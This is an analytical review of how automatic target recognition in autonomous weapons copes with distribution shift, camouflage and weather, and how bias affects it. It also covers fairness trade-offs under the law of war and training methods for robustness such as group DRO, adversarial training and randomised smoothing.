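In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. A rule that allowed a weapon to fire only when confidence exceeded 80% would probably not have stopped those errors.

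This is a good illustration of distribution shift but a poor measurement of it. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, and Simpson's account doesn't show which change made performance worse. He gave a rough figure and did not say how many images the test used.

The other well-known example is a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to detect people approaching a squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) retells the story from a book by Scharre. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

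The Marines, acting as opponents, deliberately tricked the system, apparently in a way its developers had not thought of. The developers could then add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next squad could have tried something else. The test was small, and if the same Marines had supplied the training data, they knew unusually well what the system had learned. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has advanced much further since.

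### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies can isolate causes that Simpson's example mixed together. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) studied synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images from radar echoes by day or night and in any weather. The researchers trained networks on 14 different sets of viewing angles and tested them on the angles left out of each set. Accuracy depended on how far the new angle was from the nearest training angle, not on how many angles the training data included. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), even a fairly small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, which may explain this result. More data therefore helps only if it fills gaps in the angles covered.

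The researchers also removed the vehicles from the images, and a network still scored 63.3%. Random guessing among the 40 vehicle types would score about 2.5% if they were equally common, so the network must have been using the background. When the scene changed, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem, because the same backgrounds appeared in training and testing.

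Two studies from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measured how camouflage and unfamiliar surroundings affect vehicle detection. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage and tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage material. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on infrared images from drones and tested it on two collections not used in training. One resembled the training images, while the other came from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres, although most of the training images were taken from 80 metres or higher.

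Both teams used mean average precision, which scores a detector from 0 to 100 on how well it finds the vehicles, labels them and draws boxes around them, so the score is not the percentage of correct answers.

| What changed | Score in familiar conditions | Score after the change | Score after engineers added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage (Stein and colleagues) | 86.6 | 56.8 | 69.9, with artificial camouflage |
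| Similar new collection (Eker and colleagues) | 63.3 | 50.8 | 67.5, with real local images |
| Much lower flight (Eker and colleagues) | 63.3 | 25.6 | 52.3, with real local images |

The camouflaged vehicles were mostly close and clearly visible, so the detector had more trouble telling similar types apart than finding them. That failure is the more worrying one for a weapon that may attack only certain types. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, but this recovered less than half of the lost performance. Their test set was small, and they tried only one detector.

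The infrared results are the clearest evidence that data can remedy distribution shift. About 1,000 real images from the low-flying drones doubled the detector's score on that kind of image. But an army can collect such images only if it knows where it will fight and can fly there beforehand. Ordinary colour photographs are easier to get but raised the score only from 25.6 to 30.1.

General-purpose detectors may not be good enough for an army to use without further training. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames had never been public, so no model could have trained on them. Even on a lenient version of the score, the best model reached only 29.3 out of 100. Extra training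 on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground. The team, which included several European arms companies, concluded that training on military data is still crucial. This is plausible, but they did not train a model on such data for comparison. Some of the low scores also reflected harmless errors, because a detector lost points if its box left out a tank's barrel.

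Weather affects image recognition in ways that are hard to predict. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision-language models identify 18 types of military vehicle in partly covered photographs. One model's accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points when broad vertical bars hid about 80% of the image, but by about 60 points when thin streaks imitating rain hid the same share. The wide gaps between the bars leave whole wheels and turrets visible, while thin streaks break up every part of the vehicle.

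Training another model's final layer on the military images raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 56% to 88%, but its average accuracy across all amounts of simulated snow rose only from about 30% to about 32%. A buyer who saw only the results for clear photographs would have expected a much larger improvement than the model showed in snow. The simulated streaks and specks were plain grey, however, so real weather could have a different effect.

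Ranasinghe and colleagues, working with the US Army Research Laboratory, found that distance mattered more than simulated rain. At its best setting, GPT-4o identified about 74% of military vehicles at 1 kilometre and 73% at 2 kilometres, but only 36% at 3 to 5 kilometres. In a different set of images, rain lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points when it had to name vehicles without a list of options. The models tested are two years old, and newer ones would probably do better. The researchers also noted that such large models are hard to use in real time, which matters for a small drone with little computing power.

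Bigger models do not reliably solve this problem. They did better in the tests by Liezenga and colleagues and by van Woerden and colleagues, but in *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, they were not consistently more robust in new terrain. The ranking of the detectors also changed in new terrain, so a buyer who chose the best performer on familiar terrain could have picked the wrong one.

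Evidence from military use is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The article gives no figure for analysts in those conditions, so it is unclear how much of the analysts' overall lead came from handling such conditions better. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the paper that automatic targeting detects less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged.

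### Why war differs from road traffic

Driverless cars also encounter fog, strange objects and unfamiliar cities. Their developers respond by driving more and collecting more data. This is harder for weapon developers, because Russian or Chinese missile launchers are harder to photograph from every angle than pedestrians are.

Autonomous weapons have to detect soldiers who try not to be seen, whereas most people on a road want cars to notice them. Popular Science recounts an experiment in which researchers altered a 35-mph speed limit sign and a Tesla accelerated to 85. Few people have a reason to fool civilian software like this, but in war both sides have a reason every day. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, because Russian forces were listening. Radio Svoboda's *Камуфляж «зебри»*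 describes striped "zebra" camouflage with which Russia tries to confuse Ukrainian drones. A drone is supposed to be less effective against a pattern missing from its database, but Radio Svoboda gives no measurement of how well this works.

Opponents can also learn what to imitate or hide. Anyone who recovers a drone with readable code, as investigators did in Zaporizhzhia, can find out what it looks for. If the rest of the fleet runs the same software, the finding applies to every drone in it.

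Deception also hampers the side that uses it, however. A soldier can't do much fighting while somersaulting for 300 metres, and a vehicle under netting has to stay fairly still. A military can also choose where to use a weapon, while a car has to handle whatever road its owner takes. These points limit the advantage that deception gives an opponent, but they protect civilians less. Hiding from a weapon mainly causes missed targets, whereas fighters who disguise themselves as civilians or drive ambulances give the other side a reason to suspect real civilians and ambulances, and the resulting harm doesn't fall on the fighters.

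### City streets, open sea and sky

Much of this argument concerns land warfare, and its critics can fairly object that autonomous weapons have worked for decades at sea and in air defence. Even Ramos accepts that they may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. A city street in wartime contains burned-out cars, rubble and frightened people, and any of them can look like something else. Very few things fly like a ballistic missile, so air-defence software can rely on speed and trajectory instead of appearance. Engineers also have far fewer combinations of conditions to consider than they would for a city street.

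The Patriot's record in 2003 only partly supports the objection. The batteries handled ballistic missiles well but friendly aircraft poorly. There were few kinds of object in the sky over Iraq, yet the Tornado briefly behaved like a missile. Whether harmless objects resemble the target therefore matters more than the amount of clutter.

Cheap drones are making the sky more like the street, where civilians and threats mix. Acharya, Goyette and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*, simulated a team of four defending robots directed by a vision-language model that received a picture of each approaching object. Most of the objects were hostile drones, but some were birds or civilian drones. In 240 games with three different models, the defenders went after a bird at most once. One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sent a robot after civilian drones 134 times in its 80 games,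 and the other two also did so dozens of times or more.

The simulation was deliberately simple, with still pictures and perfect sensors, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often real air defences would err. The pictures contained clues, such as colour and markings, that a better model could learn to use. But if an attacker bought the same type of drone as a local farmer and left it unpainted, its picture would contain no such clues.

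## Bias in target recognition

A target recognition system is biased when its errors consistently go in the same direction or affect the same people, places or types of object, even in good weather and familiar terrain. A good overall score can hide this bias. For example, if 3% of the people in a test use wheelchairs, a detector that misses all of them can still find 97% of people overall.

### Three meanings of bias

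In statistics, an estimate is biased if its errors tend to go in one direction instead of cancelling out. A detector that reports 110 military vehicles for every 100 present is biased in this sense, as was the Air Force's overconfident missile-recognition program.

Bias can also mean that error rates differ between groups or places. For example, a detector might give correct headcounts on average, because it misses as many people as it falsely reports, but still miss children far more often than adults.

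Bias is hard to detect when it comes from a wrong assumption in the labels. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) gives the example of assuming that men of a certain age in a specific location are lawful targets. Suppose an army labels its training images by that rule, but only 40 of every 100 such men are fighters. A model that flags all 100 would score 100% on test images labelled by the same rule, even though 60 of its flags are wrong. More testing against those labels would not reveal the errors.

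*Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines bias neutrally as any deviation from a standard, so the same software can be biased by one standard and not by another. A warehouse that hires only people who can lift 40 kilograms may hire more men than women, but UNIDIR does not count that as moral bias if the job requires the lifting. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) covers only bias that is unintended, systemic and unfair to people. That definition is closer to what governments worry about, but the neutral one is more useful to engineers, who have to specify a standard before they can measure bias.

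### How bias gets in

Training data may contain too few examples of some people. In *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, an essay for the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, the roboticist Noel Sharkey describes how Google trained a program on people's drawings of shoes. Most people drew flat shoes or trainers, and the program then classified high heels as "not shoes". In *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) warn that a system trained on too few images of wheelchair users may fail to detect them.

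War also makes data go out of date. SIPRI cites figures that put the share of people with disabilities at about 16% in peacetime and as much as 30% during conflict, so a dataset that represented a city's population before the war may not represent it a year later.

Labels depend on who assigns them and by what rule. Someone looking at drone footage of young men with rifles may have to choose between "fighter" and "civilian" without knowing that people in the area hunt, or fire into the air at weddings. Requiring several labellers to agree helps catch careless mistakes, but not errors caused by a bad instruction they all follow.

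Developers often use proxies for things that sensors cannot measure. Bruun and Bo imagine a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Experts at a SIPRI workshop discussed a hypothetical loitering munition that would spare anyone with both arms above their head. Several objected that people in different cultures may surrender in other ways, and that the munition would attack them.

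A model can also learn to rely on stand-ins that nobody chose, as the radar network did when it recognised vehicle types from the background. If most training images of fighters came from one poor district, a model could learn to associate that district's roofs or clothing with fighters.

A model's outputs can then affect the data used to retrain it. UNIDIR points out that a bank that refuses loans to a group never learns who would have repaid them. This problem is worse in war, because people killed by mistake cannot show that they were civilians, and Sharkey notes that clear information about who the casualties were is rare. If an army records the people it kills as fighters and retrains its model on those records, any errors in them will make the model more likely to misidentify similar people. An army that sends more drones wherever the model has flagged the most people will also find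 more suspects there, partly because it searched those places more.

Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, argues that AI both copies and amplifies human bias. Feedback through retraining could amplify it, but a model that nobody retrains has no such loop. That model can still do more harm than one prejudiced soldier because an army can install it in thousands of weapons.

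Finally, people can misuse or misunderstand a sound system. UNIDIR describes a weapon that fires at ships crossing a boundary, used by a commander who believes it distinguishes friendly ships from hostile ones. It would fire on friendly ships inside the boundary and ignore hostile ones just outside it. This would look like bias to the commander, although the software worked as its designers intended.

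### Tests on pedestrians

The best public measurements come from software for driverless cars. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street photographs in which people had labelled pedestrians by age, sex or skin tone. The table gives the average share of each group that the detectors missed.

| Group | Missed in all images | Missed at night |
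|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned people | 30.2% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned people | 29.7% | 44.0% |

The gap between children and adults is by far the largest. It appeared in every detector, including the two best, which missed about 5% of adults but over a quarter of children. Those two missed fewer people in both groups than the other detectors did, but the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' was higher. The images contained only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, so the figures for children are less certain, particularly at night. But the direction of the gap is well established, because *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) had already reported higher miss rates for children in all 24 of the leading methods it tested. Li and colleagues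 think size may explain the gap, since children take up fewer pixels and the detectors tended to miss small figures.

The effect of skin tone is less clear. The average gap was small, but detectors differed in which group they missed more often, and all four general-purpose ones missed light-skinned people more often. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found generally small differences by gender, ethnicity and skin tone in YOLO11, a newer detector, which did slightly better on darker skin. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the result appeared to depend on whether the test kept images that showed people of several skin tones together. Some earlier research found lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that person detectors miss dark-skinned people more often, though a particular detector might.

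Posture also affects detection, though it rarely appears on lists of protected groups. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) used joint positions to sort 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities by posture. Detectors more often missed people who were seen from the side, had their legs together or had straight arms. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. A person standing still behind a low wall combines several of these conditions.

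### Tests on faces

Pedestrian-detection studies can measure only who gets overlooked, while face-recognition tests measure who gets mistaken for someone else, which is closer to the error of taking a civilian for a fighter.

British police use Cognitec software to compare photographs of unknown people with custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software in which testers searched for 401 volunteers in a collection of about 180,000 images. At a match threshold of 0.8, searches for volunteers who were not in the collection returned false matches 0.04% of the time for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

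Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches in every group, but the software then found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for White volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers. The 9.9% figure for Black women is rough because the group contained only 60 people, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Such gaps are not inevitable. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* reports that the same laboratory found no differences between groups in an Idemia algorithm used by the Home Office. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a system for scanning crowds and found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 55, but false alerts did differ significantly at 50 and below.

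However, a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the system performs equally well across groups. At 55 the Corsight system recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men on its watchlist. Only three volunteers set off a false alert, far too few to compare false alerts between groups. Essex police paused their use of the same technology after another study found racial bias. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that one possible cause was too much training on Black faces. If so, adding training data on a group can overcorrect.

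Sharkey relied on older and cruder results. In one, Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with police photographs, and a disproportionate number of them were African-American or Latino, which is evidence of unequal errors. He also cited a British police system that correctly identified only 5% of the people it picked out of crowds. That figure isn't necessarily evidence of unequal errors, because almost nobody in a crowd is on a watchlist, and that alone could explain why most matches were wrong. His warning that a legal remedy comes too late for someone killed by a weapon does not depend on either figure.

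### From street cameras to drones

These percentages do not apply to a weapon whose camera points down from 100 metres or detects heat instead of light, but some of their causes do.

*FRTE Demographics*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two causes of unequal errors in face recognition. Software misses true matches when the photograph is poor, for example because the camera underexposed dark skin or overexposed fair skin. It makes false matches even with excellent photographs, which can happen if its training data contained too few people from a group. The exposure problem affects ordinary cameras, but skin colour should matter very little in long-wave infrared because skin of every colour gives off heat almost equally well. Having too few people from a group in the training data can cause errors with any sensor.

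*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) supports that last point, though for drones rather than people. The choice of training data affected performance more than the detector's version or size. Even the best combination missed over 40% of drones, and it did worst when drones were very small, seen against cluttered city backgrounds, or about as warm as their background. For people, clothing and ground temperature could create group differences that an ordinary camera would not show.

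The age gap probably carries over to aerial images, since everyone looks small from a height and children look smallest. Findings about side views are less useful when the camera is overhead. There is little basis for putting a number on either effect, because published comparisons of groups of people in aerial or infrared images seem scarce. In their military tests of 2025 and 2026, TNO and others compared vehicles, terrain and camouflage, not groups of people.

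The effect of failing to detect a person also depends on how the software is used. A child the software missed would be safer if the weapon attacked everyone it detected, but is put in danger if a planner uses the software to check whether civilians are near a target.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Even with excellent data, a system would not treat groups equally by every measure at once. Suppose drones watch two districts of 10,000 people each, and fighters make up 10% of the northern district and 1% of the southern one. In both, the software finds 80% of the fighters, and 80% of the people it flags are fighters.

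In the north, the system finds 800 of the 1,000 fighters. Those 800 make up 80% of its flags, so it also flags 200 civilians, or 2.2% of the 9,000 there. In the south, it finds 80 of the 100 fighters and flags 20 of the 9,900 civilians, or 0.2%. In both places 80% of flags are correct, yet a civilian in the north is 11 times as likely to be flagged as one in the south.

In general, if *p* is the base rate, PPV the share of flags that are right, TPR the share of targets found and FPR the share of civilians flagged, then

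FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The first fraction is the number of fighters per civilian, and the second is the number of wrong flags for every right one. If two districts have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the software never flags a civilian. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in a 2017 study of software that predicts reoffending.

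One could instead insist that civilians in both districts run the same risk:

| | Fighters found | Civilians flagged | Share of civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 of 1,000 | 200 of 9,000 | 2.2% | 80% |
| South, equally trustworthy flags | 80 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 0.2% | 80% |
| South, equal risk to civilians | 80 of 100 | 220 of 9,900 | 2.2% | 27% |

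In the last row, the risk is equal because the software flags 200 more civilians in the south, which benefits nobody. Reducing the risk in the north to 0.2% would also make it equal, but to keep 80% of flags right, the software would then find only about 7% of the northern fighters, and few commanders would accept that. A better detector could lower the northern risk without missing more fighters, but 98% of its flags there would be right, so the districts would still differ in the share of flags that are right.

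The calculation also assumes that the base rate of fighters is known. In war, estimates of that rate may come from the same sensors and labels whose accuracy is in question. If analysts record every flagged man as a fighter, the recorded false-positive rate is zero in both districts.

### Which equality the law requires

The law of war does not directly require either of these equalities, and SIPRI notes that none of the law's rules mentions bias. The law does require attackers to presume civilian status and to do everything feasible to verify that each target is military. The closest statistical equivalent of these duties is a minimum probability that a flag is right, which the software would have to meet in every district and for every group. Software that fell below this minimum would be unacceptable even if it treated every group equally. In the example, one flag in five is wrong in each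 district, and no reasonable reading of the presumption would let a weapon attack on such a flag alone.

Differences between groups can still matter legally. Parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians, and SIPRI argues that this duty covers the whole population, across differences in age, sex, ethnicity and disability. A negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough to violate it, even without intent. Much therefore depends on whether the military could have foreseen the bias. An army that buys a person detector today would find it hard to claim that bias affecting children was unforeseeable.

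A separate rule, the prohibition of adverse distinction, bans discrimination by race, sex, religion and similar criteria. It clearly protects people in an army's power, such as prisoners of war, but it is unsettled whether it also covers the choice of targets. If states decided that it does, false-positive rates would become more important, because they measure the risk to civilians whose conduct gives no reason to treat them differently. But the rule forbids only differences without an objective and reasonable justification. A higher false-positive rate in the north might be justifiable if it came only from the larger number of fighters there, but it would be hard to justify if it came from a lack of training images of local dress.

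Lawyers also disagree about how specific a target profile must be. Some cited by SIPRI think that general markers such as age and sex cannot replace an assessment of the individual, while others say the law leaves armies broad discretion. SIPRI sensibly excludes from that discretion any unreasonable criterion that produces foreseeable and systematic errors. A profile that covered every man of fighting age would fail this test almost anywhere.

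### Caution, fear and anger

Removing all bias would be a mistake even if it were possible. UNIDIR remarks that arguably only a random number generator that favours no outcome would be free of bias. A weapon programmed to attack one type of tank is biased towards that tank. The presumption of civilian status and a high firing threshold are both deliberate biases in favour of holding fire.

The cautious threshold depends on the task, though. It is high for labeling someone a fighter and low for reporting that a civilian may be present. A single threshold also may not protect everyone equally. At 0.8, the Cognitec software almost never produced a false match for a White volunteer but did so in about one search in ten for a Black woman.

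UNIDIR mentions the argument, made by the roboticist Ronald Arkin among others, that autonomous weapons could make less emotional and fairer decisions about force than soldiers, especially under stress and with little time. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shadow, and an angry one may want revenge. Software feels neither fear nor anger, and a drone can wait before firing because its loss costs only money. Failing to fire at a real target therefore does less harm, which justifies a higher threshold for firing.

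This advantage exists only if someone sets the higher threshold, and it shrinks when the drone is protecting soldiers who could die if it waits. The machine feels no fear or anger, but if the labels in its training data record whom soldiers shot at, they also reflect what those soldiers felt. Supporters of software for parole decisions similarly promised that it would remove the prejudices of judges. According to UNIDIR, the software learned from arrest records, which made groups that the police watched more closely appear more dangerous than they were. Finding out whether targeting software is less biased than soldiers would require testing both on the same cases and comparing their errors by group.

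### Remedies and their limits

Auditors of the data start by counting who and what is in it, and comparing that with who and what is found where the army plans to use the weapon. To audit the labels, they examine the written instructions and ask people who know the region to relabel a sample without seeing the original labels. Where investigators have established who was a civilian, auditors can check the labels against those cases. SIPRI suggests making such checks part of the legal review of new weapons and involving gender and cultural advisers when developers choose stand-in features.

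Buyers need access to a system's training data to audit it. Some government officials told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without that access, but many military systems build on large models from private companies, which may keep their training data secret. Improving the data also usually means more surveillance of minorities, because an army has to collect images and other information about a local minority to represent it accurately.

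Reporting errors by group would have exposed the gaps for children and for Black women, which an overall score hides. Engineers can then train a model to do better on the group where it performs worst. But results for small groups are uncertain, and testers can report only on groups they thought to define. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), written largely by Pentagon staff, warns that test data is often limited too, because evaluators may need more than they can feasibly collect. If a group is scarce in both the training data and the test data, the test can miss the model's errors on that group.

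Publishing evidence of a system's bias does not ensure that anyone corrects it. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A commander under pressure to find targets could likewise object to a more accurate system because it identifies fewer of them.

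Removing features that stand in for traits such as sex or poverty works best when people chose the features. Developers can delete "uses a prepaid phone" from a list of indicators, but they can't delete sex or poverty from a photograph, because a model can infer them from clothing, build or surroundings. UNIDIR gives the civilian example of lending software that ignores race but uses addresses, which are often correlated with it. Deleting a feature can also make predictions less accurate, and deleting records of group membership makes it impossible to measure errors by group.

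The most effective remedy may be not to have autonomous weapons classify people at all. Most of the experts whom SIPRI consulted would keep these weapons out of populated areas and limit them to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would exclude people, as well as buildings that are military only because of how they are used. Bruun and Bo likewise see little risk in attacks on clearly identifiable military objects where there are no civilians. These limits would prevent a weapon from mistaking a wedding party for a group of fighters, provided that it recognised objects correctly. They would also rule out many of the uses armies want these weapons for, including attacks on infantry.

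Bias can also affect the recognition of objects. Workshop participants warned that software might recognise a weapons depot by its shape and building materials, which vary between regions, and so confuse it with an ordinary warehouse. Whoever launches a weapon at a tank also has to estimate who might be standing near it. If they rely on a detector for that, its higher miss rate for children could make the estimate too low.

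## Training the algorithm to withstand variation

When a weapon's model fails in fog or against camouflage, engineers usually first try to train a better one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are on the training data. A model can have a low average loss and still do badly on rare cases. Methods for making models more robust change the training examples, the quantity that training minimises, or the number of models and sensors used to produce each answer.

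### More varied data

Data augmentation is the simplest method. Software makes altered copies of each training image, such as rotated, blurred or darkened ones, and keeps the original label, so the model learns that a truck in poor light is still a truck. This helps with changes that image processing can imitate, but does little to help the model recognize a type of truck that appears in none of the images.

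Synthetic data can fill some of those gaps. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that added artificial images of rare animal species to the training data, and a weapons developer could do the same for rare missile launchers. In domain randomisation, a simulator picks the lighting, textures, background and camera position at random for every image, often with unrealistic results. Developers hope the model will learn to rely on the launcher's shape, the one thing that stays constant, and so recognise the launcher in real scenes.

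Simulated training images may keep some features constant without anyone noticing. If the simulator never puts mud on a launcher, for example, the model may come to depend on clean edges. Engineers also have to know roughly what the missing images should look like. They did in TNO's camouflage test, but training on artificial camouflage recovered less than half of the lost performance.

### The best average and the best worst case

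More data doesn't help much if a model is still trained only to minimize its average loss. As an invented example, suppose engineers measure two models' loss in clear weather and in fog, and 10% of their images show fog.

| | Loss in clear weather | Loss in fog | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.265 | 0.40 |

Model A has the better average, but model B has the better worst case. Once fog makes up more than about 23% of the images, B has the better average too, and an enemy who moves only in fog can push that share to 100%.

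Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way of training for the worst case. Engineers specify a set *U* of distributions, each one a possible mix of conditions that the model might meet, and then look for the model *θ* that solves

min over *θ* of [ max over *Q* in *U* of E_*Q*[loss(*θ*)] ],

where E_*Q* is the expected loss if conditions follow distribution *Q*. If the conditions fall into known groups, such as clear weather and fog, each *Q* is a weighted mixture of the groups. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group. Group DRO therefore minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains. In the example it would choose model B.

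Group DRO can greatly improve accuracy on the worst group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) compared methods for predicting from census data who earns over $50,000, after a shift in people's education. Accuracy on the worst group was 8% with ordinary training, 56% with group DRO and 61% with a new variant. DRO without groups reached only 3%. One possible reason is that it puts its weight on examples that are merely odd or mislabelled.

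Group DRO is a natural remedy for the biases found in pedestrian detectors, since children could be one of the groups. But it requires a group label for every training example, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a low training loss on a small group doesn't guarantee good results on new members of it. Performance can also drop when the group itself changes. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the performance of one method that protects small groups fell by about 35% on celebrity photographs when the researchers altered the make-up of the smallest group. A model trained on "fog" as a group has the same problem in thicker fog or smoke.

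### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training looks for the worst case of each individual image. If *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *Δ* the set of allowed changes, training solves

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *Δ* of loss(*θ*; *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

An automatic search finds an allowed change to an image that makes the model's answer much worse, and the model then trains on the altered image with the correct label. Most researchers let *Δ*, the set of allowed changes, include any change that moves each colour value by at most a small amount, such as 4 steps on a scale of 255. Such changes are barely visible to people but can make an ordinary model's answers badly wrong.

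This protection reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the same architectures trained normally. The most robust model correctly classified 78.8% of ordinary images and 62.1% under attack. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so the loss of accuracy may have shrunk since.

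In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested whether adversarial training also protects against natural changes by comparing 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary counterparts. Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 82% to 74%. Of the images a model normally got right, the share it still got right under attack rose from 12% to 52%. The share rose only from 60% to 63% for images in a new style, such as sketches, and fell from 66% to 62% for corruptions such as blur. Neither difference was statistically significant. Adversarial training will therefore probably do little to help a drone see through rain.

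Newer training methods can make models more robust with less computation. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested two models that recognise a place from a photograph, much as a drone might navigate by stored images of terrain. Under attack, the unmodified models never found the right place. After the new training, they found it 47% and 55% of the time, and their scores without an attack fell by less than 5 points. Conventional adversarial training eventually did slightly better under attack, but needed about three times as much computation.

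A model trained to withstand a set of changes to its input often stays protected when an attacker searches that set with a new method. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), a model hardened against one kind of attack also withstood a standard suite of several. Protection carries over much less well to a different set of changes, as *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) found for images and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found for malware detectors. The malware paper concluded that robustness belongs to the "model-threat pairing" and not to the model alone.

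Engineers can train against several sets of attacks at once if they know them in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) treats defence against attacks the defender doesn't know about as a separate problem, "unforeseen robustness". According to *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), larger models, ensembles and training on several threats have all brought limited gains so far.

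The set of image changes usually used in training is also mostly the wrong one for weapons. It covers small changes to every pixel, such as 4 steps out of 255, whereas a camouflage net changes some pixels completely and leaves the rest alone. Engineers could define a set that includes nets, but then they would have to do the same for foliage, paint, smoke and decoys.

### A guarantee against small changes

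Adversarial training comes with no proof that a cleverer search would fail. Randomised smoothing does provide a guarantee. Instead of classifying an image once, the software makes many copies, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* in every colour value, and the most common answer has a probability of at least *p* (above one half), then no change to the image smaller than

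*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. The software can only estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so in practice the guarantee holds with a stated high confidence.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99. Then *R* is about 1.16. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a total change of √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover even one such pixel. With four times as much noise, it would cover seven, out of about 50,000 in a small image. The guarantee does cover faint changes spread across the whole picture, but mud on a licence plate changes the image far more than it allows.

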